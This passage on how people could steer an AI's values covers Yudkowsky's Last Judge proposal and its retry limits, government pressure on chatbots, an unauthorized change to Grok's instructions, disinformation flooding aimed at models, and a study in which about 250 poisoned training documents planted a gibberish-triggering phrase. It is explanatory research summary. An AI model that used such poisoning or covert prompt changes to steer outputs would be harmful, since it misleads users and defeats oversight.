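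Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, is easier to pressure than an extrapolated contributor because she is a living person whom others can bribe, threaten or deceive. Whoever appoints her can also choose someone whose opinions suit them. Arbital suggests that she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she says no, so that she cannot tell the programmers what she saw and help them adjust the result. The explosives would also give her a strong personal reason to say yes.

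Restricting the judge to one answer limits how far anyone can use her to steer the outcome. Yudkowsky's principle for programmers was similar: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But programmers can steer with an off switch if they can keep trying new designs until they like the result. If one design in ten happens to favour a particular faction, and the faction can reject all the others, it has a 27 per cent chance of success with three tries and an 81 per cent chance with sixteen.

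Yudkowsky therefore proposed a limit of about three tries and described searching through solutions for a personally convenient one as gerrymandering. But a project may need many attempts to find its mistakes, and somebody has to enforce the limit against programmers who can claim that the last failure was a technical error.

Having no check would remove these targets, but a design flaw could then ruin everything. Arbital illustrates the choice with ancient Greeks who build such an AI. If they look at the result first, they may cancel a good future because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't, a programming error may destroy their world.

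### Pressure on existing systems

Today's chatbots do not follow a formal aggregate of everyone's values, so people who want to influence them put pressure on the companies or change the text the models learn from and search. Governments have the most direct means of influence. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The finding comes from a rival government and does not separate the effect of the rules from that of Chinese training data, but it is consistent with the rules' purpose.

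The United States government has used its purchasing power to influence AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order set terms for sales to the government and did not directly change what models tell the public, but a company that trains one model for all its customers has a reason to adapt it for everyone.

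An insider can act much faster. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without permission. The change affected answers on a major social network within hours, but it was so obvious that users noticed at once, and the company reversed it. xAI then published the instructions so outsiders could check them.

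Mass publishing targets the text that an AI model draws on instead of the company that makes the model. A pro-Russian network of websites known as Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a US research group. The group suspected that the network was writing more for AI models than for human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

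A study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published in August 2025, found a much smaller effect. Across four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. The chatbots referred to these sites mostly when asked about obscure claims that reliable sources had not covered. The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Both tests measured whether chatbots repeated particular falsehoods, often after searching the web, and neither showed that the network had changed a model's values.

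Flooding may not require millions of pages. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which they planted harmful documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The experiment did not test whether so few documents could change a model's values, which is a much more complex effect than producing gibberish.
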